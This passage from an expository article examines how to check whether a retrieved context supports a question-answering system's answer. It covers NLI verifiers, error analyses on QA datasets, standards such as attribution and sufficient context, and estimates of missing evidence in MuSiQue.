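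This is a good result for a model that had never trained on SQuAD 2.0. Sulem, Hay and Roth's BERT model, which had trained on that dataset, abstained on almost the same share of its unanswerable questions, 78%. But the two tests are not equivalent, because Chen and colleagues' reader had trained on Natural Questions, and some of the answers it proposed may have been easier to reject than the wrong answers crowdworkers had planted. On the other hand, about 7% of the questions labelled unanswerable do have answers, so some of the answers the model was marked wrong for accepting may have been right.

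How useful these rates are depends on how often the context lacks an answer. Suppose the reader always finds the reference answer when there is one. If half the questions are unanswerable, about 21% of the accepted answers are unsupported and 18% of the rejected ones are good. If one question in ten is unanswerable, 3% of the accepted answers are unsupported, but two thirds of the rejected ones are good. This verifier would therefore reject many good answers from a system that usually finds the right passage.

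### Choosing which questions to answer

The main experiment tested whether entailment helps a system choose which questions to answer. It followed *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), which found that standard models are overconfident on questions from unfamiliar sources. Chen and colleagues trained their reader on Natural Questions and tested it on that dataset, TriviaQA, SQuAD 2.0, Jia and Liang's adversarial questions, and BioASQ. They ranked the answers by confidence and measured F1 on the highest-ranked ones.

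To combine the two models, they used a formula with two inputs, the reader's probability for its answer (p_QA) and the NLI model's probability of entailment (p_NLI):

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁p_QA + w₂p_NLI)))

They set the weights w₁ and w₂ using 100 held-out examples from Natural Questions. At 20% coverage, the reader's own confidence gave an F1 of 81.6. The combination raised this to 87.1, which cut the shortfall from a perfect score by about 30%.

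The reader proposes only one answer per question, so the verifier can change the order of the answers but cannot find better ones. At 100% coverage, the system gives every answer whatever the order, so F1 is the same with or without the verifier.

The model trained on both NQ-NLI and MNLI performed best. Without using the reader's confidence, both this model and the one trained on NQ-NLI alone ranked answers about as well as the reader did. The models trained only on MNLI or on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, did much worse on average. Chen and colleagues concluded that a model trained only on ordinary NLI data is not an effective verifier by itself.

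The MNLI model did, however, rank answers better than the reader on SQuAD 2.0 and the adversarial questions, where an altered word or an added sentence often decides whether an answer is right. It trailed the reader most on Natural Questions, where the questions resembled the reader's training data. F1 also counts only matches with the reference answer, so a verifier loses credit when it gives "Ted Danson" a low rank for lack of support. Some of the MNLI model's poor score on Natural Questions may reflect correct rejections, but F1 doesn't show how many.

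Part of the improvement could also come from adding a stronger language model. The reader was based on BERT, while the verifier used the more recent RoBERTa and two T5 models. Chen and colleagues compared their system with a combination of two readers, but both readers had the same design. They also trained a RoBERTa model on the same mixture of data with full passages as premises, following Mishra and colleagues. Their own system clearly outperformed it, mainly on SQuAD 2.0 and the adversarial questions, so a stronger model cannot explain all of the improvement.

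They then removed parts of the conversion, using the MNLI model throughout to keep the training data the same. Results fell on all the datasets when they placed the answer after the question instead of forming a statement. Results also fell when they used the original sentence as the premise instead of the rewritten one. But on Natural Questions and BioASQ, the full passage worked better as the premise than the rewritten sentence, which suggests that the sentence often left out evidence from elsewhere in the passage.

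In *Using contradictions improves question answering systems*, Fortier-Dubois and Rosati (2022) tested a similar design on seven datasets with a reader trained on SQuAD. At 20% coverage, the average F1 was 72.8 using the reader's confidence, 67.6 using entailment alone and 75.0 using both. Adding entailment to confidence gained 2.2 points, less than Chen and colleagues' 5.5, but the pattern is the same. Entailment alone again did better than the reader's confidence on SQuAD 2.0, with an F1 of 37.3 compared with 30.5.

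### What 300 errors looked like

Chen and colleagues then read 300 errors made by their best NLI model, 100 each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD 2.0. An error here means that the model rejected an answer that the dataset counts as correct, or accepted one that the dataset counts as wrong.

| Cause | The verifier's verdict | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
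| Wrong context | Rejected a correct answer | 23 | 42 | 2 |
| Insufficient context | Rejected a correct answer | 11 | 16 | 4 |
| Entailment mistake | Rejected a correct answer | 39 | 14 | 56 |
| Entailment mistake | Accepted a wrong answer | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Faulty conversion or rewriting | Either | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Different span chosen | Accepted an answer scored as wrong | 3 | 13 | 7 |
| Error in the dataset's answers | Accepted an answer scored as wrong | 5 | 11 | 10 |

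In the wrong-context cases, the reader gave the expected answer but the passage did not support it. For example, one question asks who developed the central processing unit (CPU). The reader answered "John von Neumann", which matches the reference. The premise states only that in 1945 von Neumann distributed a paper about an early computer, *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*. It does not mention a CPU, so the NLI model rejected the answer.

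Chen and colleagues argue that the rejection was right. The reader had reached the expected answer for the wrong reason, and a user who checked the passage would not find support for it. In this analysis, "correct" means only that an answer matches the dataset. Crediting von Neumann alone with the CPU is debatable, since J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly also worked on the EDVAC's design. A passage with full evidence might have shown that the question has no simple answer.

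In the insufficient-context cases, by contrast, the passage contains the evidence, but outside the sentence that the verifier received. When asked who sang "It Must Have Been Love", the reader answered "Roxette". The premise describes Roxette as a Swedish pop rock duo and names its members. The passage later lists the song among several US number-one hits. The NLI model was right that the premise did not support the answer, but a verifier that read the whole passage should have accepted it.

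The decontextualizer could hardly have prevented this. Its task was to clarify references using earlier sentences, and "Roxette are a Swedish pop rock duo" was already clear. It also rewrote the sentence without access to the question, so nothing prompted it to look for a song title. Chen and colleagues suggest a version that takes the question as input and gathers all the relevant information.

The errors in the last two rows of the table also mostly come from problems in the dataset. Either the prediction was an acceptable variant of the reference, as in the Branson example, or the reference was incomplete or wrong. Counting these 49 cases and the 67 with the wrong context, the verifier was arguably right and the dataset wrong in 116 of the 300 "errors". In TriviaQA, the total is 66 of 100.

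Conversion and rewriting caused only 18 errors, but some of these reveal a weakness in the method. When asked how old the vice president of the United States is, the reader answered "Mike Pence". The converter produced "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States", which is a sensible statement but leaves out age. A passage could easily entail that statement, and the verifier would then accept an answer to a different question.

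Plain entailment mistakes were the largest group, with 135 of the 300. For the question "who is darrell brother in The Walking Dead?", which misspells Daryl, the reader answered "Daryl" and the NLI model accepted it, although Daryl's brother is Merle Dixon. Another question is about the results of railroad development in Florida. The passage mentions a railroad along the east coast, then says that towns grew and farmland "was cultivated along the rail line". The NLI model rejected the claim that these were results of the railroads.

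Chen and colleagues count that rejection as a mistake, and most readers would probably agree. But the passage does not state that the railroad caused the growth, so a very strict reader could call the rejection correct. The boundary between an entailment mistake and a wrong context depends partly on how much a reader may infer.

### From the verifier's errors to a claim about datasets

Chen and colleagues drew their conclusion about datasets from the wrong-context cases. The percentages in the table are shares of the verifier's errors, not of the dataset, so the 42% for TriviaQA does not mean that 42% of its passages fail to support their answers. If the verifier were wrong on 20% of TriviaQA's questions, for example, the wrong-context cases would make up 0.42 × 20%, or about 8%, of all questions.

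Even with the true error rate, this calculation would give only a minimum. When the reader gives a correct but unsupported answer and the verifier accepts it, the verdict agrees with the dataset and counts as a success, so the case cannot appear in the sample of errors. There may be many such cases, because the labels in NQ-NLI also made the verifier more likely to accept these answers. TriviaQA's audit is a better guide to how often the evidence is missing, because it sampled questions rather than errors.

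The three authors classified the errors themselves. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.78, which is fairly high for such judgements. But they knew what the study was about, and some of their disagreements were over whether a context was wrong or merely insufficient. The distinction matters because only a wrong context means the dataset has credited an unsupported answer. A few cases may be misclassified, but this could not explain the difference between 42 cases in TriviaQA and 2 in SQuAD 2.0.

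The verifier's other errors could affect the comparison, because the more entailment mistakes there are among a dataset's 100 errors, the fewer can be wrong contexts. SQuAD 2.0 had 68 entailment mistakes and TriviaQA had 16. But the datasets also differed when only rejected correct answers were counted. Wrong contexts outnumbered entailment mistakes by three to one in TriviaQA, while entailment mistakes outnumbered wrong contexts by 28 to one in SQuAD 2.0. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that the passages for Natural Questions and TriviaQA came from a search, while SQuAD's question writers had the passage in front of them.

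Fortier-Dubois and Rosati's results offer some independent support for this explanation, although they did not analyse the results this way. They ranked answers by entailment and, separately, by how little the passage contradicted them. The two measures differ when the passage leaves the matter open, as in the *Good Place* example. A check for contradiction may therefore let a correct but unsupported answer through, which raises the F1 score. If a dataset contains many such answers, ranking by contradiction should do better than ranking by entailment.

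| Dataset | Question writers saw the passage | F1 by entailment | F1 by lack of contradiction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | No | 65.3 | 69.1 | +3.9 |
| Natural Questions | No | 79.9 | 82.1 | +2.2 |
| BioASQ | No | 74.2 | 75.5 | +1.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Yes | 37.3 | 37.7 | +0.4 |
| HotpotQA | Yes | 80.6 | 79.8 | −0.8 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Yes | 43.6 | 42.8 | −0.8 |
| SQuAD | Yes | 92.5 | 90.9 | −1.6 |

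These scores are for 20% coverage. At both 20% and 50% coverage, contradiction has its largest advantages on the three datasets whose questions came before their passages. This is only suggestive, because the differences are small and the datasets also vary in subject and passage length. But it fits the idea that matching gives credit for answers that an entailment test would reject.

Chen and colleagues' experiment does not fully support the word "encourage" in their conclusion. They did not train one reader on supported answers and another on unsupported ones to compare how often each answered without evidence. Their examples show that a reader trained on Natural Questions gave unsupported answers and received full credit for them. It is reasonable to infer that such credit makes a model more likely to answer, and the experiments with negative passages by the Wrocław team and by Clark and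 Gardner support this inference more directly.

The study shows that some passages in Natural Questions and TriviaQA do not support the stored answers, and that an entailment test can find some of these cases. An answer is therefore not verified just because it matches the dataset's. The results are also evidence that verification was hard in 2021, for two separate reasons. The 135 entailment mistakes were failures of the NLI model, which a better model could avoid. The 67 wrong-context cases would remain under any model, since even a verifier that judged support perfectly would be marked wrong on all of them.

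### Whether to guess or reject

Chen and colleagues don't settle whether a system should make an educated guess or reject the answer when the evidence covers only part of a question. They think the choice depends on the application. A quiz player would want "John von Neumann" even with weak evidence, because a wrong guess does little harm. A student who needs a source for an essay would benefit more from learning that the passage doesn't mention the CPU.

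Exact match and F1 always give credit to a guess that matches the reference answer, even if the passage does not support it. With an entailment score, designers can set a threshold below which the system declines to answer, or shows the answer with a warning that the passage does not confirm it. But if they choose the threshold to maximise agreement with the reference answers, they will again favour guesses that the context does not support.

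## What counts as enough information

Whether a verifier is right to reject an answer, as in the example about Florida's railroads, depends on how much support the context must provide. Researchers have used at least five standards of support, and the choice of standard can greatly change how many of a dataset's questions count as answerable.

### Five standards

| Standard | The context passes if | The test needs |
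|---|---|---|
| Answer string | It contains the words of the reference answer | The reference answer |
| Minimal facts | It has enough facts to pick out the answer, even if it leaves parts of the question unconfirmed | A reader who tries to answer |
| Entailment | A reader would conclude that the question and answer, joined into a statement, are true | A proposed answer |
| Attribution | A reader would affirm that statement with "According to this source" in front of it | A proposed answer |
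| Sufficient context | It establishes some answer, whichever one that is | Only the question and context |

Joshi and colleagues used the string test to select TriviaQA's documents and the minimal-facts test to audit them. The other three standards need more explanation.

In formal logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world where the premise is true. Language researchers have mostly used a looser definition from 2006, which requires only that a typical reader of the premise would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true", given common background knowledge. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) describes an early dispute over this wording. Annie Zaenen and colleagues wanted a precise limit on how much world knowledge a reader may use. Christopher Manning replied that annotators should judge as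 people naturally do. The field never formally settled the question, but the builders of later datasets, including MNLI, mostly took Manning's side, so there is no agreed list of what counts as common knowledge.

The attribution standard comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023). A statement s is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence. The statement must make sense by itself, so a short reply has to be expanded first. In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, "25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A source that dates his birth to February 1943 and the album's release to November 1968 supports this statement, because the standard allows simple arithmetic.

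Raters apply the standard in two steps. Before they see the source, they decide whether they understand the response. Then they decide whether the source supports all of it. Bohnet and colleagues used the same two steps.

Attribution and entailment usually agree, but the wording matters when a reader already knows the answer. Someone who has watched *The Good Place* could read the passage about the afterlife and conclude that Ted Danson plays the bad guy, but should hesitate to affirm "According to this passage, Ted Danson plays the bad guy".

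Rashkin and colleagues also applied their standard to 200 reference answers from QReCC, a dataset of conversational questions that draws partly on Natural Questions. Raters understood 99% of the answers and found 87.8% of those attributable to the accompanying passage, compared with 22% to 25% for two models that wrote their answers without seeing the passage. About one reference answer in eight therefore lacked full support, even though the passages were supposed to contain the answers.

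### Sufficiency without a reference answer

Entailment and attribution tests require a proposed answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead ask whether the context has enough information to answer the question at all. They call a context C sufficient for a question Q if and only if there is an answer A′ that is "a plausible answer to the question Q given the information in C". "Plausible" means that A′ could be an answer to the question, as a location could be for a question about someone's birthplace.

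The paper also describes the idea less formally. A context is sufficient if it has all the information necessary for a definitive answer, and insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. This is stricter than a literal reading of the formal definition. For example, Ted Danson is a plausible answer to the question about the bad guy because he is an actor in the show, but the passage does not establish that he is the right one. The paper's examples follow the stricter wording, so that wording is the better guide to what the definition means.

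The definition is unusual in that it needs no reference answer. A system can therefore check whether the context is sufficient for a real user's question, which has no stored answer. Errors in a dataset's reference answers also cannot affect the label.

A context can also be sufficient for a false answer. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) illustrate sufficiency with a question about which laboratory's Room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. Their sufficient context states that the error is named after Room 404 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, where the central database of error messages was stored. But Robert Cailliau, who helped develop the web at CERN, has called this story a myth. The context is still sufficient because it gives a definite answer. Attribution has the same limitation, since Rashkin and colleagues leave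 the reliability of the source to a separate evaluation.

Entailment of an answer implies sufficiency. Write S(A) for the statement that the answer to Q is A. The two standards are then:

- Entailment of a given answer A: C entails S(A).
- Sufficiency: there is some A′ such that C entails S(A′).

A context that entails the answer being tested is sufficient, because sufficiency requires only that the context entail some answer. But a sufficient context may support a different answer from the one being tested. For example, the passage about the first periodic table with eight columns points to Newlands, while the reference answer is Mendeleev. The passage arguably provides sufficient context, but it does not entail the reference answer. The same thing happens when the context describes someone who shares a name with the person the question writer had in mind.

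This argument assumes that both tests allow the same amount of inference and that the context is consistent. In formal logic, a contradictory text entails every statement, including every possible answer, but Joren and colleagues class contradictory contexts as insufficient. The looser definition of entailment avoids this problem because a reader would not normally accept both conflicting claims.

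A sufficiency check can therefore help a system decide whether to answer, but it can't verify the answer. The passage about Newlands could pass the check, and a model could still answer "Mendeleev".

### Hard cases

The cases about Bob, Ali and Mia below come from Joren and colleagues, who decided which are sufficient. The running times example comes from Rashkin and colleagues. The remaining entries apply the definitions above.

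| Question and context | Answer tested | String | Minimal facts | Entailed | Attributable | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Bob born? His mother was born in New York. | New York | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| The same, but his mother is Alice, and all of Alice's children were born in New York. | New York | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What country does Ali live in? Ali lives in Paris. | France | No | Probably | Probably | Debatable | No |
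| The same, but Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend. | France | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What sport does Mia play? Mia from New York plays basketball, and Mia from California plays volleyball. | Basketball | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Which Harry Potter film came out in 2008? A complete list shows films in 2007 and 2009 but none in 2008. | None of them | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Debatable |
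| How long is the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy? Its three films run for 178, 179 and 201 minutes. | 558 minutes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The string test wrongly accepts the first context about Bob, where "New York" is only his mother's birthplace, and wrongly rejects the running times because the number 558 does not appear in the context.

Joren and colleagues call the first context in Ali's case insufficient because Ali might live in Paris, Texas. Most readers would assume Paris, France, so the context probably entails the answer under the loose definition of entailment. If so, entailment holds without sufficiency, but only because the sufficiency test requires more certainty here.

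The sentence about the train removes the doubt only for a reader who knows that Marseille is in France and that no train runs there from Texas, and neither fact is in the context. In another example, the question is who originally voiced the character whose series *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* is from. According to the context, this is a video game, and Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse. The automatic rater that Joren and colleagues used rated the context insufficient because the reader must infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. They did not count this rating as an error, although that inference seems easier than the one about trains.

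The context about Mia is sufficient because it answers the question whichever Mia the asker meant. It doesn't establish "basketball" as the answer, and the best reply would mention both women. This judgment is hard to reconcile with another case, a question about the spouse of a cast member from *King of the Mountain*. The rater found that context insufficient because the film has many cast members and nothing specifies which one the question is about. Joren and colleagues also list this question as ambiguous, but they accept that its context is insufficient.

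The Harry Potter question falsely presupposes that a film came out in 2008. Its context supports the definitive reply that none did, but the question asks for a film, so "none" may not count as a plausible answer. Joren and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using only the 452 questions with true premises from *FreshQA*, a dataset about changing facts. When the context shares the false presupposition, as in the CERN example, even a strict entailment test cannot detect the mistake, and only a source outside the context could reveal it.

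To answer the question from the running times, a reader must use common knowledge about which films make up the trilogy and assume that the question is about the cinema versions. Joren and colleagues do not count a context as sufficient if it leaves out specialised knowledge, but whether the list of films is specialised knowledge depends on the reader.

### An automatic rater

To label more contexts, Joren and colleagues had a language model judge sufficiency. They prompted it to list the questions it would need to work through, including any about arithmetic or the original question's hidden assumptions. The model then answers these, explains its conclusion and labels the context 1 or 0. The one-shot version of the prompt adds a worked example, in which the question is what year the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The context is sufficient because it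 includes both the publisher's name, the British Railways Board, and the fact that it operated until 2001.

Human experts labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts to test the method. The pairs came from Natural Questions, FreshQA and two other datasets. The team made the pairs difficult by including closely related information that did not answer the question. Just over half of the contexts were sufficient.

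| Method | Sees the reference answer | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with one example | No | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| FLAMe, a smaller rating model | No | 87.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro without an example | No | 87.0% | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | Yes | 82.6% | 93.8% | 72.6% |
| Answer string present | Yes | 80.9% | 87.0% | 75.8% |

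Precision here is the share of the contexts a method accepted that were sufficient, and recall is the share of sufficient contexts that it accepted. The best rater made 8 errors in 115 instances, a sample small enough that its accuracy on similar material could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%.

As the definitions predict, the contexts that the entailment model accepted were nearly always sufficient, but it missed some sufficient ones (17 of 62). Joren and colleagues conclude that judging sufficiency is a different and more complex task than judging entailment. Their comparison only partly supports this, because Gemini was also a much stronger model than the 11-billion-parameter T5 behind TRUE-NLI. A fairer test would have used Gemini for both tasks.

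The entailment model also had an advantage, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave it the best F1 on the same 115 instances. They accepted any context in which the model gave at least one section an entailment probability above 0.05. Even so, the model was right on only two more instances than the string test. On this set, the string test wrongly rejected 15 sufficient contexts and wrongly accepted 7 insufficient ones.

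### How much of MuSiQue lacks the evidence

Joren and colleagues then applied the Gemini rater to three datasets. It labeled the context sufficient for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions, whose sources people had chosen by hand. The share was much lower for HotpotQA, but the team had used a search to find its passages, so that result is weak evidence about the dataset itself.

The most surprising result was for MuSiQue, where the rater judged the context insufficient for 55.4% of 500 questions sampled from the subset labelled answerable. MuSiQue combines single-step questions into questions that require two to four steps, and supplies 20 passages with each, including one meant to support each step. Joren and colleagues cut off each context at 6,000 tokens, but allowing 10,000 made almost no difference, so truncation doesn't explain the result.

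Either MuSiQue is missing many facts, or the rater often fails to connect facts that are there. The rater was 93% accurate on 115 test instances, but these included some multi-step questions and none from MuSiQue, so it may not be as accurate on that dataset.

The effect of rater error can be estimated. Let s be the true share of sufficient contexts, r the rater's chance of accepting a sufficient context, and f its chance of accepting an insufficient one. The share it accepts is then sr + (1 − s)f. On the test instances r was about 0.94 and f about 0.08. The rater accepted 44.6% of the MuSiQue contexts, so

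s = (0.446 − f) / (r − f)

The table keeps f at 0.08 and varies r.

| Chance of accepting a sufficient MuSiQue context | Implied share that is really insufficient |
|---|---|
| 94%, as on the test instances | 57% |
| 85% | 52% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 50% | 13% |

The second row assumes that the rater has a 94% chance of success at each step and that its errors are independent. It uses the mix of questions reported by Iratni (2025) in *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*: 1,252 with two steps, 760 with three and 405 with four. Errors that accumulate across steps in this way would change the result very little. The rater's errors would explain most of the result only if it missed about half of the sufficient contexts.

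Long chains of reasoning may lead the rater to misjudge whether a context is sufficient. Joren and colleagues categorized questions that models answered correctly even though the rater had judged the context insufficient. One category was "too many hops". In their example, a reader has to compare lists of cycling events and winners year by year to find who won three races in the same year. If the lists are complete, the context contains the necessary information, though combining it is laborious. They also list rater error as a category, but don't report how common either category was.

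Other evidence suggests that MuSiQue has missing facts. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026) examined 6,401 steps from MuSiQue's development set. In 27.3% of them, the search found the passage that MuSiQue marks as evidence, but a language model classified the retrieved text as lacking the fact needed for the step. Under a stricter per-step count, the figure was about 9%. If facts were missing independently across steps, about 56% of questions would be affected at the first rate and 22% at the second.

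The higher estimate matches Joren and colleagues' result, but this is weak confirmation because both depend on a language model's judgement. Mo and colleagues compared their judge with human annotation on 200 steps, and the two agreed on 92%. In 12 of the 16 disagreements, the judge labelled the step unanswerable and the human did not, so the judge's errors inflate the share of missing facts. But the 9% is a share of all steps, including those where the search never found the marked passage, and any missing fact in those steps would not have been counted.

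The performance of newer models suggests an upper limit on the share of MuSiQue contexts that are insufficient. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2026 on 790 MuSiQue questions. The models averaged 87.4% with the full context and 65.4% without the evidence for one step. Removing the same amount of unrelated text left accuracy at 87.3%, so the loss came from the missing evidence. If the models always succeed when the context is sufficient and otherwise succeed 65.4% of the time, an average of 87.4% would mean that about 36% of the contexts are insufficient. The share would be lower if the models sometimes fail with sufficient contexts.

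This limit is rough. The 790 questions are the ones the team managed to rebuild for a new benchmark, so they may have fewer faults than average. A fact that a passage only implies may also be easier to guess than one whose evidence has been deleted. Still, the true share seems more likely to be between about a fifth and a third than above a half. A share of a fifth to a third would be a serious fault in a dataset whose questions are all supposed to be answerable, but people would have to read a sample of the contexts to establish the figure.

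Using evidence that people have already marked avoids the need for the rater. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) counts a context as sufficient if it includes a complete set of evidence that the benchmark's annotators chose. This method is only as reliable as the annotations, and the reliability of MuSiQue's annotations is in doubt.

### Objections to strict and loose standards

A strict standard rejects answers that almost any reader would accept. In one example from Rashkin and colleagues, a response states that John Mayer created a charitable fund in 2002. The document refers to the fund's creator only as "mayer", but later mentions that the foundation auctions "john mayer items" such as guitar picks. The trained raters accepted the response, while two of the paper's authors, acting as experts, rejected it because the document might be about someone else. A user would probably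 find that rejection unhelpful. The same standard would also reject "Annie Lennox" as an answer to the TriviaQA question about Eurythmics.

Loose standards have the opposite fault of accepting guesses. The phrase "most likely true" does not specify a probability. If a context makes one answer 60% likely, a reader might reasonably call it the most likely answer, but a system that accepted 100 such answers would be wrong about 40 times. Rashkin and colleagues' phrase "chosen level of confidence" doesn't specify a probability either, though it makes clear that someone has to choose one.

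Even with a fixed standard, people disagree about what a text implies. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski sampled 100 premise-hypothesis pairs from each of five NLI datasets and had 50 people rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 judgements each.

Ratings for most pairs clustered around one value, as they should if disagreement were only random error. But about 20% of pairs had a substantial second cluster, and models that allowed for several clusters generally predicted held-back ratings at least as well as models with only one. In one case, people differed over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. Averaging such ratings could produce a value that few raters gave.

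More context did not reduce disagreement when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had raters judge 300 pairs of words, shown alone, in sentences or with a full paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts take more effort to read, which could make ratings more erratic, but the ratings also tended to form separate clusters more with sentences and paragraphs than with single words. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that showing people a whole passage would make them agree about whether it supports an answer.

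These disagreements affect the training of verifiers. Chen and colleagues trained their NLI models on MNLI. For 100 pairs from that dataset, the majority of the new raters agreed with the original label only 71% of the time. Part of the difference may come from converting slider positions into three labels. But careful readers would probably also disagree about some of the 135 entailment mistakes that Chen and colleagues counted.

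People can disagree about a label even when only one is correct. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a failed attempt to collect judgements about sentences with an unstated action, such as "she began the book". Typically only one label was correct, and people disagreed because they found it hard to imagine a different scenario.

Training and detailed guidelines may help annotators agree. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately gave only brief instructions, whereas Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time annotators. The trained annotators' agreement about attribution ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 across four datasets, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with the two experts was lower, at 0.54 and 0.61 on the two datasets compared. People can learn to apply a standard consistently and still apply it more leniently than the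 people who wrote it intended.

### Degrees of sufficiency

A yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a context that nearly answers a question from one that is irrelevant. Joren and colleagues suggest a rater that gives a score instead. Zhang and Wu's Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark (2026) has five levels. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes one of them as partial support from which a reader can still infer the answer. Ali's home in Paris might belong at that level.

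More evidence does not always make a correct answer more likely. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) tested a model on questions that require a chain of three facts. Given only the first two facts, the model answered correctly just 6% of the time, but its original confidence score was 0.71. A confidence estimator trained on contexts with different facts missing gave a more realistic 0.16. The model's success rate rose only when the last fact was added. The models that Tao and colleagues tested did much better with a fact missing, perhaps because the researchers sometimes removed an earlier fact and left in the last one, which usually contains the answer. A grade based on how many of the required facts are present could therefore be badly misleading.

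Mohammadi instead scores each part of a question separately. A student might ask an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, which English test score is required and whether a 70% average is enough. If the reference material covers only the first two, the assistant should answer those and say that it cannot answer the third.

This method also has a verdict for answers that overstate the material. For example, if the material states that most programmes require a score of 6.5, the reply "the score needed is 6.5" leaves out "most". Such cases are hard to judge. Before Mohammadi added this verdict, a language model and the author agreed on 28 of 30 parts. They agreed on 18 in a new sample after the change, and on 20 in a third sample with clearer rules. The samples are small, and some disagreements came from the author's mistakes, but the results suggest that a finer scale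 can make labels less reliable.

Scoring by parts works when each part has its own answer, as in the student's question. It works less well when one answer must meet several conditions, because a single unmet condition makes the whole answer wrong. An example is the SQuAD 2.0 question about the battle after which Union forces left Jacksonville for good.

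## Why an answer is hard to verify completely

In the Jacksonville question, the two words "for good" decide whether the context supports the answer, and a quick check could easily miss them. Chen and colleagues concluded from their verifier's errors that fully verifying an answer is hard, but they did not set out the steps from faulty datasets to that conclusion. A fuller argument has five premises:

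1. A question often has several conditions, and a verifier must check all of them.
2. The evidence may be far from the sentence that contains the answer, or spread over several documents.
3. Someone must decide which background knowledge the verifier may assume.
4. The labels for training and testing verifiers often come from datasets that treat a correct answer as a supported one.
5. To show that a context lacks an answer, a verifier has to read all of it.

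Only the fourth premise is about datasets. The others would make verification hard even if every dataset were perfect.

### Checking every condition

Suppose a question has five conditions, and a verifier judges whether the context meets each one. If the verifier is right 95% of the time on each condition and its errors are independent, the chance that all five judgements are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

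These errors mostly affect supported answers. If the context meets all five conditions, one mistake causes a wrong rejection, so the verifier rejects 23% of supported answers. If the context meets only four, the verifier accepts the answer only when it wrongly judges the fifth condition to be met and judges the other four correctly. The chance of that is 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or about 4%.

The main objection to the 77% figure is that errors are seldom independent. A verifier that misreads a passage will probably misjudge several conditions at once. If its errors always coincided, all five judgements would be right 95% of the time, so a realistic figure lies between 77% and 95%.

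A verifier could also judge the answer as a whole, without listing the conditions. Results on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) introduced, suggest what this gains and loses. Its test set has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, each with a source document and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) compares a commercial checker, which splits each claim into parts and asks several language models questions about each part, with one of those models reading each claim whole.

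| | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One model, whole claim | 89.1% | 66.6% |
| Full system, claim in parts | 81.9% | 77.2% |

As the calculation predicts, checking the parts catches more unsupported claims and rejects more supported ones. The full system also combines the verdicts of two or three models, so splitting is not the only difference, but some individual cases fit the explanation. On summaries of news articles, the system was right about 15 claims that the single model got wrong, 8 of them because it read the summary one sentence at a time and found a single wrong detail. It accepted only 71% of the supported claims from Wikipedia, compared with 88% for the single model, and sometimes rejected a claim over a trivial missing detail.

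### Evidence in several places

Chen and colleagues' verifier received only one sentence, so it could not accept "Roxette" when the song title came later in the passage. A RAG system can lose evidence even earlier, because it usually splits documents into short pieces, called chunks, and searches for the most relevant ones. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives examples. When the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the chunk with the answer referred only to "the country", so the search ranked it low and returned a vaguer chunk about the Philippines' location. When the question was which of two defendants received the longer prison term, the system found both terms but passed only one to the model, and the model named the defendant who had received four years instead of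 the one who had received eight.

Giving the verifier more text helps if the text contains the missing evidence. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports written by AI agents, tested a verifier that retrieves extracts for each claim. Retrieving four extracts instead of two raised its accuracy from 77.0% to 79.3% and its cost by about 35%. *DEER* does not give the verifier whole reports or long documents, because irrelevant text can mislead it and raise the cost.

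Even with all the evidence, a verifier has to connect it. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) compared a small specialised checker, MiniCheck 7B, with OpenAI's o1, a much larger model. They gave o1 nine worked examples and scored both models by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

| Source of the claims | MiniCheck 7B | o1 with examples |
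|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | 82.0 | 85.4 |
| Hover (facts from several documents) | 74.9 | 85.3 |
| CoverBench (complex claims, including tables) | 59.3 | 75.1 |

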